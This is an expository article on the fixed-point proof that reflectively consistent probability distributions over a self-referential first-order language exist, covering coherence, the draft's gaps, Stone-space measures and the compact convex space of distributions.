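# The fixed-point proof that reflectively consistent probability distributions exist

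## What the theorem says and what is needed to follow its proof

In mathematical logic, a reflectively consistent probability distribution assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language and stays accurate even when those sentences are about the probabilities themselves. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved in 2013 that such distributions exist. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, their short draft, adds to a formal language a symbol that names the distribution, and shows that some distribution over the enlarged language is accurate about its own probabilities, up to an error smaller than any positive fraction. The proof turns the demand for self-consistency into a question about fixed points (roughly, points that a map leaves where they are), then applies a general theorem that guarantees a fixed point exists. It does not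 construct the distribution.

### The logical vocabulary

A first-order language consists of symbols for objects, functions and relations, logical symbols such as "and", "not" and "for all", and rules for combining these symbols into sentences. The standard example is the language of arithmetic, which has symbols for 0, 1, plus and times. Below, L is a first-order language that can express arithmetic and name every rational number. It is also countable, meaning that we can list its sentences one after another.

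A theory is a set of sentences that serve as axioms, and it is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. T is a consistent theory in L that contains enough arithmetic for the constructions below. Examples include Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC, the usual axioms for sets.

A model consists of a collection of objects and an interpretation of each symbol, which together make every sentence of the language either true or false. A model of T is one in which every sentence of T is true. There are many such models, and they differ in which of the sentences that T neither proves nor disproves are true. The set of all sentences true in a single model is a complete theory, meaning that it is consistent and contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. One can think of a complete theory as a full description of one way things could be, as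 far as the language can describe them.

The compactness theorem of logic guarantees that a set of sentences has a model if every finite part of it does. Suppose we add a new name c to L, and add to T the infinitely many sentences 0 < c < 1/2, 0 < c < 1/3, 0 < c < 1/4 and so on. Any finite number of these hold if c is a small enough positive fraction. So T has a model in which they all hold, and in that model c is greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction. The errors of a reflective distribution are infinitesimals of this sort.

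Gödel's method assigns each sentence a number, so a formula about numbers can also serve as a formula about sentences. The term 'φ' names the number of the sentence φ. By the diagonal lemma, assumed here without proof, for any formula B(x) with one free variable there is a sentence G such that T implies "G if and only if B('G')". G is therefore equivalent in T to the claim that G itself has the property B expresses.

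Tarski's theorem on truth is the best-known use of the lemma. Suppose the language had a symbol True such that, for every sentence φ, True('φ') held exactly when φ did. The lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to "not True('G')". Then G holds exactly when it doesn't, so no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can contain such a symbol. One standard remedy is to discuss truth from within a second language, a metalanguage, whose resources must exceed those of the first, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* explains. Another is to leave the troublesome sentences without a truth value. Christiano and his co-authors object that this second remedy puts no bound on how many sentences, including harmless ones, end up undefined. Their objection is in the introduction excerpted in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, from the Machine Intelligence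 Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted the work. They asked instead whether a symbol for probability could be nearly accurate for every sentence.

### The statement

The language L' is L with one new function symbol, P. P takes the number of a sentence and returns a number, so L' contains sentences such as P('φ') < 1/2. φ may itself contain P, so L' also has sentences about the probabilities of sentences about probabilities. T has no axioms that mention P, so at this point P could stand for any function.

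A distribution ℙ is a function that assigns each sentence of L' a number from 0 to 1. It is coherent if there is some way of drawing complete theories of L' at random such that, for every sentence φ, ℙ(φ) is the probability that the theory drawn contains φ. It follows that contradictions get probability 0, equivalent sentences get the same probability, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

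The theorem is then this. For every consistent theory T in L there is a function ℙ from the sentences of L' to [0,1] such that:

1. ℙ is coherent;
2. ℙ(φ) = 1 for every φ in T;
3. for every sentence φ of L' and all rational numbers a and b, if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

The reflection statements of ℙ are the sentences "a < P('φ') < b" for which a < ℙ(φ) < b is true. A coherent distribution is reflective if it gives probability 1 to all of its own reflection statements. For example, if ℙ(φ) is 0.7, a reflective ℙ gives probability 1 to "0.69 < P('φ') < 0.71", and to the same statement with bounds as close to 0.7 as one likes, but it need not give probability 1 to "P('φ') = 0.7". The bounds a and b may lie outside [0,1]. Otherwise, because the inequalities are strict, sentences with probability exactly 0 or 1 would have no reflection statements.

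Coherence prevents ℙ from meeting the last condition by giving probability 1 to every sentence of the form "a < P('φ') < b", true or not. In any one model P('φ') has a single value, so no complete theory places it both between 0.1 and 0.2 and between 0.8 and 0.9. Two sentences that never occur together in a complete theory cannot both have probability 1. A reader asked about this possibility in the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), the post in which he presented the result.

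Another reader in the same discussion was uneasy that the implication runs only from the actual value ℙ(φ) to a sentence that gets probability 1. But something very close to the converse follows without further assumptions. If ℙ gives "a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b" a probability above zero, then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b. To see why, suppose ℙ(φ) were below a, and pick a rational c below ℙ(φ). By reflection, "c < P('φ') < a" would have probability 1, so "a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b" would have probability 0, which is a contradiction. The case above b is the same. The theorem is therefore inexact only in that one direction uses < and the other uses ≤. One of the authors replied that he would have preferred exact statements, but that he also never relies on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers when he writes code. I think the comparison is apt up to a point, although a floating-point error has a definite size and this one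 is smaller than any positive rational number.

### The function and the symbol

ℙ and P are easy to confuse, but the theorem only makes sense if they are kept distinct. ℙ is an ordinary mathematical object that we study from outside the language. P is a symbol inside L', and different models interpret it differently. Condition 3 as a whole is a fact about ℙ, and it is not a sentence of L' because ℙ does not occur in L'. The individual reflection statements, such as "0.69 < P('φ') < 0.71", are sentences of L', and there is one for each φ, a and b that qualify.

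One can write down an internal counterpart, with the symbol in both places, but it causes trouble. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) contains a short proof of inconsistency in a related setting, a formal theory with its own probability predicate and the rule that whatever one can prove in the theory has probability 1. The proof adds the axiom "if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1". The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence λ equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". Suppose λ has probability 1. By the new axiom, "λ has probability 1" also has probability 1. But that sentence implies the negation of λ, so the negation has probability 1 too, which is impossible. Hence λ does not have probability 1. Since λ is equivalent to this statement, we have proved λ, so by the rule λ has probability 1, which is a contradiction and makes the theory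 inconsistent.

A reflective ℙ avoids contradiction because the function ℙ and the symbol P may differ by an infinitesimal. Take λ equivalent to "P('λ') < 1". If ℙ(λ) were below 1, then "−1 < P('λ') < 1" would be a reflection statement and have probability 1, so λ would also have probability 1, a contradiction. Therefore ℙ(λ) = 1. This means ℙ assigns probability 1 to "P('λ') < 1", which is false of ℙ itself. But ℙ also assigns probability 1 to "P('λ') > 0.999" and to every sharper bound of that kind. In the models that carry all the probability, P('λ') is below 1 by an amount smaller than every positive fraction, like the number c above. Yudkowsky's illustration was a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own probability is below 0.3.

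Reflection is true of ℙ, but ℙ can't assign probability 1 to the general statement that it is reflective. The draft includes a proof that this would lead to a contradiction.

### How the draft came about

Christiano had the idea and developed it with others at a series of MIRI workshops, according to *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth*, MIRI's notice of a lecture he gave at Harvard in October 2013. In Yudkowsky's account, Christiano arrived at a week-long workshop planning to derive probabilistic reflection from a fixed-point theorem. He and three others spent the week proving that one version after another could not work. A day after the workshop should have ended, they found a version that looked as if it might work.

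The theorem was motivated by a problem in artificial intelligence. By Löb's theorem, a result close to Gödel's, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness, that is, that everything provable in it is true. It can prove this only for weaker theories. A program that accepted a successor only after proving the successor's reasoning sound would therefore seem to need a weaker successor each time. The authors hoped that a reasoner using probabilities instead of proofs could trust its own conclusions. Yudkowsky cautioned that the theorem did not yet remove this obstacle, not least because it gave no way to compute the distribution.

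MIRI released the draft on 22 March 2013, and readers began correcting it publicly almost immediately. The most serious objection concerned a missing mark in the theorem, which as first printed required reflection only for sentences φ of L, the language without P. A reader pointed out that this version was trivial and that ℙ could take just the values 0 and 1, and suggested that a metalanguage might have been introduced by accident.

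Reflection is easy to satisfy if it applies only to sentences of L. Since T has no axioms about P, we can expand any model of T by interpreting P as the function that returns 1 for the sentences of L true in that model and 0 for the false ones. If ℙ puts all its probability on the complete theory of this expanded model, every reflection statement about a sentence of L holds. This does not conflict with Tarski's theorem, because P expresses truth only for L, the language without P.

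One of the authors conceded the point but answered that the proof established the stronger claim, for all sentences of L', and the statement had only left out the prime. Another participant showed why the trick fails for the corrected version. Let G be equivalent to "P('G') < 0.5". If ℙ(G) is 0, reflection makes G certain, and if ℙ(G) is 1, reflection makes its negation certain. A reflective distribution must therefore give some sentences probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

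A smaller restriction remains. T is a theory in L, so its axioms cannot mention P, even where one would naturally want them to. Peano arithmetic, for instance, has an induction axiom for each formula of L but none for formulas that contain P. A reader suggested allowing axioms in L' as long as they are consistent with the reflection statements of every coherent distribution. Christiano came to agree that this looked workable but did not change the paper.

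The paper seems never to have gone beyond a draft. In May 2013, MIRI's *Four Articles Added to Research Page* (2013) described it as an early draft, last updated on 2 April 2013. More than a year later, qmaurmann (2014), in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, still called it a preprint, and there is no sign of a journal version. Confidence in the theorem therefore rests on the argument itself and on the readers who checked it publicly. The paper is also terse, and one reader wrote the online *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* partly to expand the passages that were too brief to follow.

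### The proof in five sentences

Let A be the set of all coherent distributions over L' that give every sentence of T probability 1. A is nonempty and compact (a topological generalization of being closed and bounded), and it contains every mixture of any two of its members. Define a map f that sends each ℙ in A to the set of all members of A that give probability 1 to every reflection statement of ℙ. Each set f(ℙ) also contains every mixture of any two of its members, and it is nonempty because the compactness theorem supplies a model of T in which P has the values that the reflection statements of ℙ require. The map also has a closed graph, meaning that if a sequence of inputs converges and outputs chosen from their image sets converge too, then the limit of the outputs belongs to the image set of the limit of the inputs. Under these conditions, the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's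 fixed-point theorem yields a ℙ that belongs to f(ℙ). This ℙ gives probability 1 to its own reflection statements.

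## Coherent distributions over sentences

Coherence, the theorem's first requirement, means that ℙ(φ) is the chance of finding φ in a randomly drawn complete theory. This definition explains why the values behave like probabilities, but it is hard to check, because a list of sentences and numbers does not show whether a random draw lies behind it. A second definition looks only at the numbers. It counts ℙ as coherent if, for all sentences φ and ψ:

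1. ℙ(φ) is never negative;
2. ℙ(φ) = 1 if φ is a tautology, which here means any sentence that logic alone proves;
3. ℙ(φ) = ℙ(ψ) if φ and ψ are equivalent, meaning that logic alone proves "φ if and only if ψ";
4. ℙ(φ) = ℙ(φ and ψ) + ℙ(φ and not ψ).

The first definition implies the second. Every complete theory contains all tautologies, and it contains both or neither of two equivalent sentences. If it contains φ, it also contains exactly one of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ". Taking probabilities gives the four conditions.

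The converse is the more substantial result, since it constructs a random draw using only these conditions on individual sentences. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, compares it to the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem, which represents certain functions on a space of functions by measures. Yuan believes that the logician Haim Gaifman was the first to prove the converse.

If φ is a tautology, condition 4 implies that ℙ(ψ) and ℙ(not ψ) add up to 1, so no value exceeds 1 and contradictions get 0. The conditions also imply that ℙ(φ or ψ) = ℙ(φ) + ℙ(ψ) if φ and ψ contradict each other. A single rule can replace conditions 2 to 4. Whenever one can prove that exactly one of several sentences is true, their probabilities add up to 1. *No Good Logical Conditional Probability* uses this rule as its definition of coherence. Under this rule, equivalent sentences φ and ψ get equal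 values. Exactly one of φ and "not ψ" is true, and exactly one of ψ and "not ψ" is true, so ℙ(φ) and ℙ(ψ) both equal 1 − ℙ(not ψ).

### An example with four numbers

Take two sentences φ and ψ that are logically independent, so that all four ways of affirming or denying them are consistent. A coherent ℙ gives these four combinations non-negative numbers that add up to 1, for instance:

| Combination | Probability |
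|---|---|
| φ and ψ | 0.4 |
| φ and not ψ | 0.3 |
| not φ and ψ | 0.2 |
| not φ and not ψ | 0.1 |

These numbers fix the probability of every sentence built from φ and ψ with "and", "or" and "not". ℙ(φ) is 0.7, ℙ(ψ) is 0.6, ℙ(φ or ψ) is 0.9, and the probability of "φ if and only if ψ" is 0.5. Logical independence does not require the probabilities to multiply. Here ℙ(φ and ψ) is 0.4, while 0.7 × 0.6 is 0.42. However, if we kept 0.7 and 0.6 and lowered ℙ(φ and ψ) to 0.2, the last row would have to be −0.1, so no random draw could produce those values.

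If logic proved that φ implies ψ, the second row would have to be 0. Coherence therefore demands that ℙ respect every logical relation between sentences, however hard the relation is to discover. Yuan's example is a very distant digit of π. A person who has not computed the digit might reasonably give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10, but a coherent distribution that gives the axioms of arithmetic probability 1 must already give the correct digit probability 1. It can be uncertain only about what the axioms leave open, such as whether Peano arithmetic is consistent. (This demand is also why no computable distribution can be coherent with respect to first-order logic, as *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* notes.)

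### Drawing a theory one sentence at a time

The draft by Christiano and his co-authors proves the converse by describing a random process that outputs complete theories. List the sentences of the language as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. The process goes through the list and at each step adds either the next sentence or its negation. Write Cₙ for the conjunction of everything it has added after n steps, and let C₀ be some tautology. At the next step the process adds φₙ₊₁ with probability

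ℙ(φₙ₊₁ | Cₙ) = ℙ(Cₙ and φₙ₊₁) / ℙ(Cₙ),

and otherwise adds "not φₙ₊₁". This ratio is the conditional probability of φₙ₊₁ given the choices so far. In the example, the process adds φ with probability 0.7. It then adds ψ with probability 4/7 if it added φ, and with probability 2/3 if it did not. The chance of getting both is 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4, as it should be.

The same cancellation happens at every length, so the process arrives at a given Cₙ with probability exactly ℙ(Cₙ). It never arrives at an inconsistent one, because contradictions have probability 0. The full set of choices is therefore consistent too, since a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them. The set is also complete, because every sentence appears somewhere in the list. (The draft skips sentences that earlier choices already settle. This makes no difference, since such sentences have conditional probability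 1 or 0 anyway.)

It remains to show that the finished theory contains a given sentence φ with probability ℙ(φ). Follow the number ℙ(φ | Cₙ) as n grows. It changes with each random choice, but the average of its possible next values is always its present value. To see this, write ψ for the next sentence on the list. The average over the two choices is

[ℙ(Cₙ and ψ and φ) + ℙ(Cₙ and not ψ and φ)] / ℙ(Cₙ),

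and by condition 4 this equals ℙ(Cₙ and φ) / ℙ(Cₙ), which is ℙ(φ | Cₙ). A sequence of random quantities with this property is a martingale, and the standard example is a gambler's fortune in a series of fair bets. In the example, the conditional probability of ψ starts at 0.6. The choice about φ moves it to about 0.571 with probability 0.7 or to about 0.667 with probability 0.3, and the average of these is still 0.6.

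When the process reaches φ, it adds φ or its negation, and from then on the conditional probability of φ is 1 or 0. By the martingale property, the average of this final value is the starting value, ℙ(φ). The average of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so the theory contains φ with probability ℙ(φ), as required. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* expresses some uncertainty about why the draft needs the value to settle at 0 or 1. The draft needs this because the martingale property alone only gives the value's average. No martingale convergence theorem is needed, because the value settles at a definite step, when the process reaches φ.

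After any finite number of steps, the probabilities of the possible outcomes add up to 1. The process also defines a probability distribution in the limit, even though each complete theory results from infinitely many steps and may have probability 0. To see this, we can run the whole process on one random number u between 0 and 1. We divide the interval from 0 to 1 into a part of length ℙ(φ₁) for φ₁ and a part of length ℙ(not φ₁) for its negation, then divide each part again in the proportions that the process uses for φ₂, and so on. At every stage u lies in one piece, so it determines a complete theory. The probability of a set of theories is the length of the set of numbers u that lead to it. A single theory can therefore have probability 0, just as a single point has length 0, while all the theories together have probability 1.

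### What the draft's axioms leave out

The draft's only axioms are condition 4, the rule that tautologies get probability 1, and the rule that contradictions get probability 0. Readers who tried to derive the rest could not show that ℙ(φ and ψ) equals ℙ(ψ and φ), or that the values stay within any bounds.

The order of the conjuncts matters to the proof. In condition 4 as written, the new sentence comes at the end of the conjunction, but in the martingale calculation it comes between Cₙ and φ. One reader noticed this mismatch and concluded that the proof needed an extra axiom giving equivalent sentences equal values.

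The three axioms do not imply coherence, as the following counterexample shows. Let p and q be independent sentences, neither of them a conjunction, and take two coherent distributions, one that gives "p and q" probability 1/2 and another that gives it 1/4. To assign a probability to a sentence, find its leftmost component by repeatedly taking the first half until the result is not a conjunction. If this component is p, use the first distribution, and otherwise use the second. Adding a conjunct on the right of a sentence doesn't change its leftmost component, so both sides of condition 4 use the same coherent distribution and the condition holds. Tautologies get 1 and contradictions get 0 under either distribution. But "p and q" gets 1/2 and "q and p" gets 1/4, so the function gives equivalent sentences different probabilities and is not coherent.

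The simplest repair is to add condition 3. With it, the rule about contradictions becomes redundant, because for a contradiction χ both "χ and χ" and "χ and not χ" are equivalent to χ, so condition 4 says that ℙ(χ) is twice itself. Readers also found a repair that keeps three axioms and changes only the order of one conjunction:

ℙ(φ) = ℙ(φ and ψ) + ℙ(not ψ and φ).

Suppose φ is equivalent to "not ψ". Then "φ and ψ" is a contradiction, so the new axiom gives ℙ(φ) = ℙ(not ψ and φ). Applying the axiom again to "not ψ", with φ as the second sentence, gives ℙ(not ψ) = ℙ(not ψ and φ) + ℙ(not φ and not ψ). The last term is 0 because that conjunction is also a contradiction, so ℙ(φ) = ℙ(not ψ). Any sentence therefore has the same value as any negation equivalent to it. If two sentences φ and θ are equivalent, both are equivalent to the negation "not not φ", so they have the same value. I like this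 trick, but the longer list is easier to understand.

Neither repair rules out negative values. Suppose four complete theories, one for each row of the table above, have the weights 0.8, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, and the value of a sentence is the total weight of the theories that contain it. Tautologies get 1 because the weights add up to 1. The other axioms also hold, and equivalent sentences get equal values. But "(not φ) and ψ" gets −0.4, and φ gets 1.3. Condition 1 excludes this assignment, and the upper bound of 1 then follows from the other conditions.

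The draft also has a small slip at the start of the random process, where it begins with an empty set of sentences and cites the axiom about contradictions to give this set probability 1. Starting from a tautology avoids having to define an empty conjunction.

None of these gaps invalidates the main theorem. The function in the theorem takes values in [0,1] by definition, and equivalent sentences automatically get equal values when coherence is defined by the random draw.

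### Theories instead of models

The draft's definition of coherence requires a probability measure over models, not over complete theories. Any infinite set can be the domain of some model, so the models form a proper class, a collection too large to be a set. This creates a technical difficulty because ordinary probability theory assigns probabilities only within sets. When asked about this, Christiano said he meant a probability space whose outcomes are some set of models, and was making no claim about a space of all models.

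Complete theories avoid the problem because they form a set. Each is a set of sentences, and the sentences are countable, so the set of all complete theories is about as large as the set of real numbers. Using theories instead of models loses nothing that matters for ℙ, because ℙ depends only on which sentences are true, and two models that agree on all sentences have the same complete theory. Every complete theory also has a model, by Gödel's completeness theorem.

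### The Stone space

A commenter under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* proved the converse differently, using standard measure theory instead of a random process. For each sentence φ of a language, let [φ] be the set of complete theories that contain φ. The language's Stone space is the set of all its complete theories, with the sets [φ] as basic open sets. The set [φ and ψ] is the intersection of [φ] and [ψ], [not φ] is everything outside [φ], and two sentences have the same set exactly when they are equivalent.

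We can try to define a measure by giving the set [φ] the size ℙ(φ). Condition 3 ensures that each set gets only one size. Conditions 1, 2 and 4 ensure that sizes are non-negative, that the whole space has size 1, and that the union of two non-overlapping sets has a size equal to the sum of their sizes. This measure is only finitely additive, and it is defined only on the sets [φ]. A probability measure in the usual sense must be countably additive, which means that the same sum rule also holds for an infinite sequence of non-overlapping sets.

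The sizes of the sets [φ] are countably additive, although finite additivity does not guarantee this in general. Some finitely additive measures on the whole numbers, for instance, give each single number size 0 and the set of all of them size 1. To see why this cannot happen here, suppose [φ] is the union of infinitely many non-overlapping sets [φ₁], [φ₂], [φ₃] and so on. Then no complete theory contains φ together with "not φ₁", "not φ₂" and all the other negations, so these sentences are inconsistent. By the compactness theorem, finitely many of them are already inconsistent. So finitely many of the sets cover [φ], and since the sets do not overlap, the rest are empty and add nothing to the sum of the sizes. Carathéodory's extension theorem then extends the sizes in exactly one way to all the sets that can be built from the sets [φ] by complements and countable unions.

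Coherent distributions therefore correspond one to one with probability measures on the Stone space, and the natural notions of convergence for distributions and measures agree.

We need countable additivity to pass from single sentences to infinite sets of them. Suppose T is an infinite set of sentences and ℙ gives each of them probability 1. Then the random theory lacks any particular sentence of T with probability 0, and by countable additivity it lacks at least one of them with probability 0. So the random theory contains all of T with probability 1. The same argument applies to the infinitely many reflection statements of a reflective distribution.

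Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, mention an old objection to countable additivity: all experience is finite, so nothing could justify an assumption about infinite unions. The objection has little force here, because the four conditions mention only finitely many sentences at a time and countable additivity then follows by compactness. But the choice between countable and finite additivity does affect what we say about infinite sets of theories. According to *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, every reflective distribution puts all its probability on non-standard models, in which arithmetic has numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. The same post constructs a merely finitely additive measure on standard models that meets many of the same requirements, and it attributes the difference to countable additivity.

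### Earlier work and the condition on quantifiers

The idea of assigning probabilities to sentences is much older than the draft. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, credit the philosopher Rudolf Carnap with the first programme of this kind. Carnap's language had names and finitely many one-place predicates, but no "for all" or "there is". Gaifman introduced arbitrary probabilities over a full first-order language in work dating from 1964, and Dana Scott and Peter Krauss then extended that work considerably. Hutter and his co-authors later extended the theory to higher-order logic, which can also quantify over functions.

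The definition that Gaifman and Snir use, published decades before the draft, fills the draft's two gaps by requiring non-negative values and equal values for equivalent sentences. Their models all have the ordinary natural numbers as their objects, so they also require, as the draft does not, that the probability of "some number has property B" be the least upper bound of the probabilities of "n₁ has B or … or nₖ has B", over all finite lists of numbers. Later authors named this the Gaifman condition.

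The Gaifman condition is a strong requirement. If ℙ gives Peano arithmetic probability 1, then for each number it gives probability 0 to the claim that the number encodes a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. The condition then forces "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to have probability 0. But by Gödel's second theorem this sentence is consistent with the axioms, so a distribution that is merely coherent may give it a positive probability. Gaifman and Snir call it dogmatic to give a consistent sentence probability 0, since no later evidence can raise that probability, and they show that less dogmatic distributions must be more complex to define. Hutter and colleagues prove that no distribution can both satisfy the Gaifman condition and give every satisfiable sentence a positive probability.

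The theorem about reflection would fail if the draft required the Gaifman condition, at least when T is as strong as ZFC, because a reflective distribution violates it. The earlier sentence λ is equivalent to "P('λ') < 1" and has ℙ(λ) = 1. T proves that "P('λ') < 1" is equivalent to "there is a positive whole number n such that P('λ') < 1 − 1/n", so this existential sentence also has probability 1. But for each n, reflection gives probability 1 to "P('λ') > 1 − 1/n", so every instance of the existential sentence has probability 0, as does every finite disjunction of instances. The Gaifman condition would therefore give the existential sentence probability 0 instead of 1.

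### When the language contains P

Everything so far holds for any countable first-order language, including L'. The four conditions constrain ℙ but do not connect it with the symbol P, which they treat like any other function symbol.

A coherent distribution over L' can give probability 1 to false statements about its own probabilities. Since T leaves P unconstrained, we can take any model of T and interpret P as the function that returns 0 for every sentence. Let ℙ be the point mass on the complete theory of this model. Then ℙ is coherent and gives probability 1 to every sentence of T. It also gives probability 1 to both "0 = 0" and "P('0 = 0') = 0". If we had instead interpreted P as the function that returns 17 everywhere, ℙ would give probability 1 to "P('0 = 0') = 17".

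Self-referential sentences do not change this. Let ψ be the sentence "P('G') < 1/2", where G is again the sentence equivalent to ψ in T. In the table of four numbers for G and ψ, the two middle rows must be 0 because they are the cases where G and ψ differ in truth value. Coherence therefore requires ℙ(G) = ℙ(P('G') < 1/2), but it permits any common value between 0 and 1. For example, a coherent ℙ can assign probability 0.9 both to G and to the claim that P('G') < 1/2, although this violates reflection.

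## The space of coherent distributions and its topology

Coherence alone does not make a distribution reflectively consistent, because many coherent distributions assign wrong probabilities to statements about themselves. Christiano and his co-authors look for a reflectively consistent distribution in the set A of all coherent distributions over L' that give each sentence of T probability 1. To apply a fixed-point theorem, they need A to be non-empty and convex, and they need a notion of closeness between distributions under which A is closed and compact.

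### Distributions as points in a cube

If we list the sentences of L' as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, a distribution ℙ becomes an infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, namely ℙ(φ₁), ℙ(φ₂), ℙ(φ₃), … Just as three such numbers give a point in a cube, this sequence gives a point in a cube with infinitely many dimensions, one for each sentence.

Most points of this cube are not coherent. For the independent sentences φ and ψ from the earlier table, the coordinates (ℙ(φ), ℙ(ψ), ℙ(φ and ψ)) of a point mass are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 0). In these three coordinates, the coherent distributions fill the tetrahedron with those four points as corners. The numbers in the table, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, are the weights of the corners, and they place ℙ at (0.7, 0.6, 0.4). The impossible values 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 give a point outside the tetrahedron.

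The draft uses the product topology on the cube. Its basic open sets restrict finitely many coordinates to open intervals and leave the rest free. For example, one such set consists of every ℙ with 0.6 < ℙ(φ₁) < 0.8 and ℙ(φ₅) < 0.1. *An invitation to extension domination* (2022) describes the same topology for Keisler measures, the counterpart of coherent distributions for formulas with free variables.

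In this topology, a sequence ℙ₁, ℙ₂, ℙ₃, … converges to ℙ if ℙₖ(φ) approaches ℙ(φ) for each sentence φ. The speed of convergence may differ between sentences. Gannon (2021), in *Sequential approximations for types and Keisler measures*, shows this in the notation by putting two subscripts, one for ε and one for the formula, on the number of terms after which the values stay within ε of their limit.

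### A distance between distributions

A single number can measure how far apart two distributions are:

d(ℙ, ℚ) = ½ |ℙ(φ₁) − ℚ(φ₁)| + ¼ |ℙ(φ₂) − ℚ(φ₂)| + ⅛ |ℙ(φ₃) − ℚ(φ₃)| + …

The weights add up to 1, so the distance never exceeds 1. Listing the sentences in a different order would change the distances but not which sequences converge.

Convergence in this distance is the same as convergence sentence by sentence. If d(ℙₖ, ℙ) goes to 0, so does the difference between their values at each φₙ, because it is at most 2ⁿ times the distance. Conversely, if the values converge at every sentence, the distance eventually falls below any bound, such as 0.01. The terms after the seventh add up to at most 1/128, which is less than 0.008, so the distance is below 0.01 once the differences at the first seven sentences are all below 0.002.

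For example, let T be Peano arithmetic and let C be a complete theory in L' that contains T. For each k there is another complete theory Cₖ that contains T and agrees with C on φ₁, …, φₖ. Adding to T each of these k sentences that C contains, and the negation of each of the others, gives axioms that an algorithm can still list. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (in Rosser's version), these axioms leave some sentence undecided, so they have a completion other than C, which we can take as Cₖ.

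Let ℙₖ be the point mass on Cₖ, and ℙ the point mass on C. The first k terms of d(ℙₖ, ℙ) are 0 and the rest add up to at most 1/2ᵏ, so ℙₖ converges to ℙ. ℙₖ(φ₁₀) equals ℙ(φ₁₀) for every k ≥ 10, but ℙₖ(φ₁₀₀₀) may differ from ℙ(φ₁₀₀₀) until k = 1000. However large k is, there is still some sentence that has probability 1 under one of the two distributions and 0 under the other.

A distance also simplifies the proofs. In a metric space, a set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members, and it is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member. Both tests can fail in more general spaces. They work here because L' is countable, so the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are enough to define a distance that takes every sentence into account.

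### Non-empty and convex

The set A is non-empty because it contains the point mass described earlier, which puts probability 1 on the complete theory of a model of T in which P returns 0 for every sentence.

A set is convex if it contains every mixture tℙ + (1 − t)ℚ of two of its members, for t between 0 and 1. Suppose ℙ and ℚ are in A. Toss a coin that lands heads with probability t, then draw a complete theory by the method for ℙ after heads and by the method for ℚ after tails. The theory drawn contains φ with probability tℙ(φ) + (1 − t)ℚ(φ), so the mixture is coherent. It gives every sentence of T probability t + (1 − t) = 1. (One mathematician questioned the convexity of A in public, but he had taken A to contain only reflective distributions.)

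The fixed-point theorem also requires A to lie in a vector space whose topology is Hausdorff and locally convex. We can use the space of all functions from the sentences of L' to the real numbers, with addition and scaling defined sentence by sentence and with the product topology. This space is Hausdorff, meaning any two different points have non-overlapping open sets around them. Two different functions differ at some sentence, and we can put non-overlapping open intervals around their values there. The space is also locally convex, meaning every open set around a point contains a convex open set around that point. The basic open sets are convex because a mixture of two numbers in an interval stays in the interval.

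### Closed and compact

Suppose distributions ℙₖ in A converge to some point ℙ of the cube. A point is in A exactly when it satisfies the four conditions for coherence and ℙ(φ) = 1 for every φ in T. Written out for all sentences, these are infinitely many conditions, each an equation or a ≥ between at most three coordinates. If the coordinates of every ℙₖ satisfy such a condition, so do their limits. Hence ℙ is in A, and A is closed. A strict inequality can fail in the limit. For example, 1/k > 0 for every positive integer k, but 1/k converges to 0.

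To prove that A is compact, we take any sequence ℙ₁, ℙ₂, ℙ₃, … in A and first find a subsequence whose values at φ₁ converge. We cut the interval from 0 to 1 in half. At least one half contains the values at φ₁ of infinitely many terms, so we keep that half, or the left one if both qualify, and cut again. The intervals shrink to a single number. For each interval in turn, we pick the next term in the sequence whose value at φ₁ lies in that interval. This gives a subsequence whose values at φ₁ converge to that number.

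We then choose a subsequence of this one whose values at φ₂ converge, a further subsequence whose values at φ₃ converge, and so on. Each subsequence keeps the convergence already obtained. There may be no term that belongs to all of them, so we form a diagonal sequence from the first term of the first subsequence, the second term of the second, and so on. From its nth term onwards, the diagonal sequence lies within the nth subsequence, so its values at φₙ converge. This holds for every n, and the limit belongs to A because A is closed.

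*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* instead cites Tychonoff's theorem that every product of compact spaces is compact. In full generality, this theorem is equivalent to the axiom of choice, which permits infinitely many arbitrary selections at once. The extraction above does not need that axiom because it follows a fixed rule at every step.

A limit in A can have features that no term of the sequence has. Let T again be Peano arithmetic. For each positive integer k, take the model whose objects are the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, …, interpret P as the constant function 1/k, and let ℚₖ be the point mass on the resulting complete theory. The sequence ℚ₁, ℚ₂, ℚ₃, … does not converge, because the probability of "1/P('0 = 0') is an even number" alternates between 0 and 1. By compactness, though, some subsequence has a limit ℚ in A. This limit gives probability 1 to "P('0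 = 0') > 0", because every ℚₖ does, and to "P('0 = 0') < 1/m" for each m, because every ℚₖ with k > m does. Under ℚ, P('0 = 0') is therefore a positive infinitesimal with probability 1, whereas under each ℚₖ it is 1/k.

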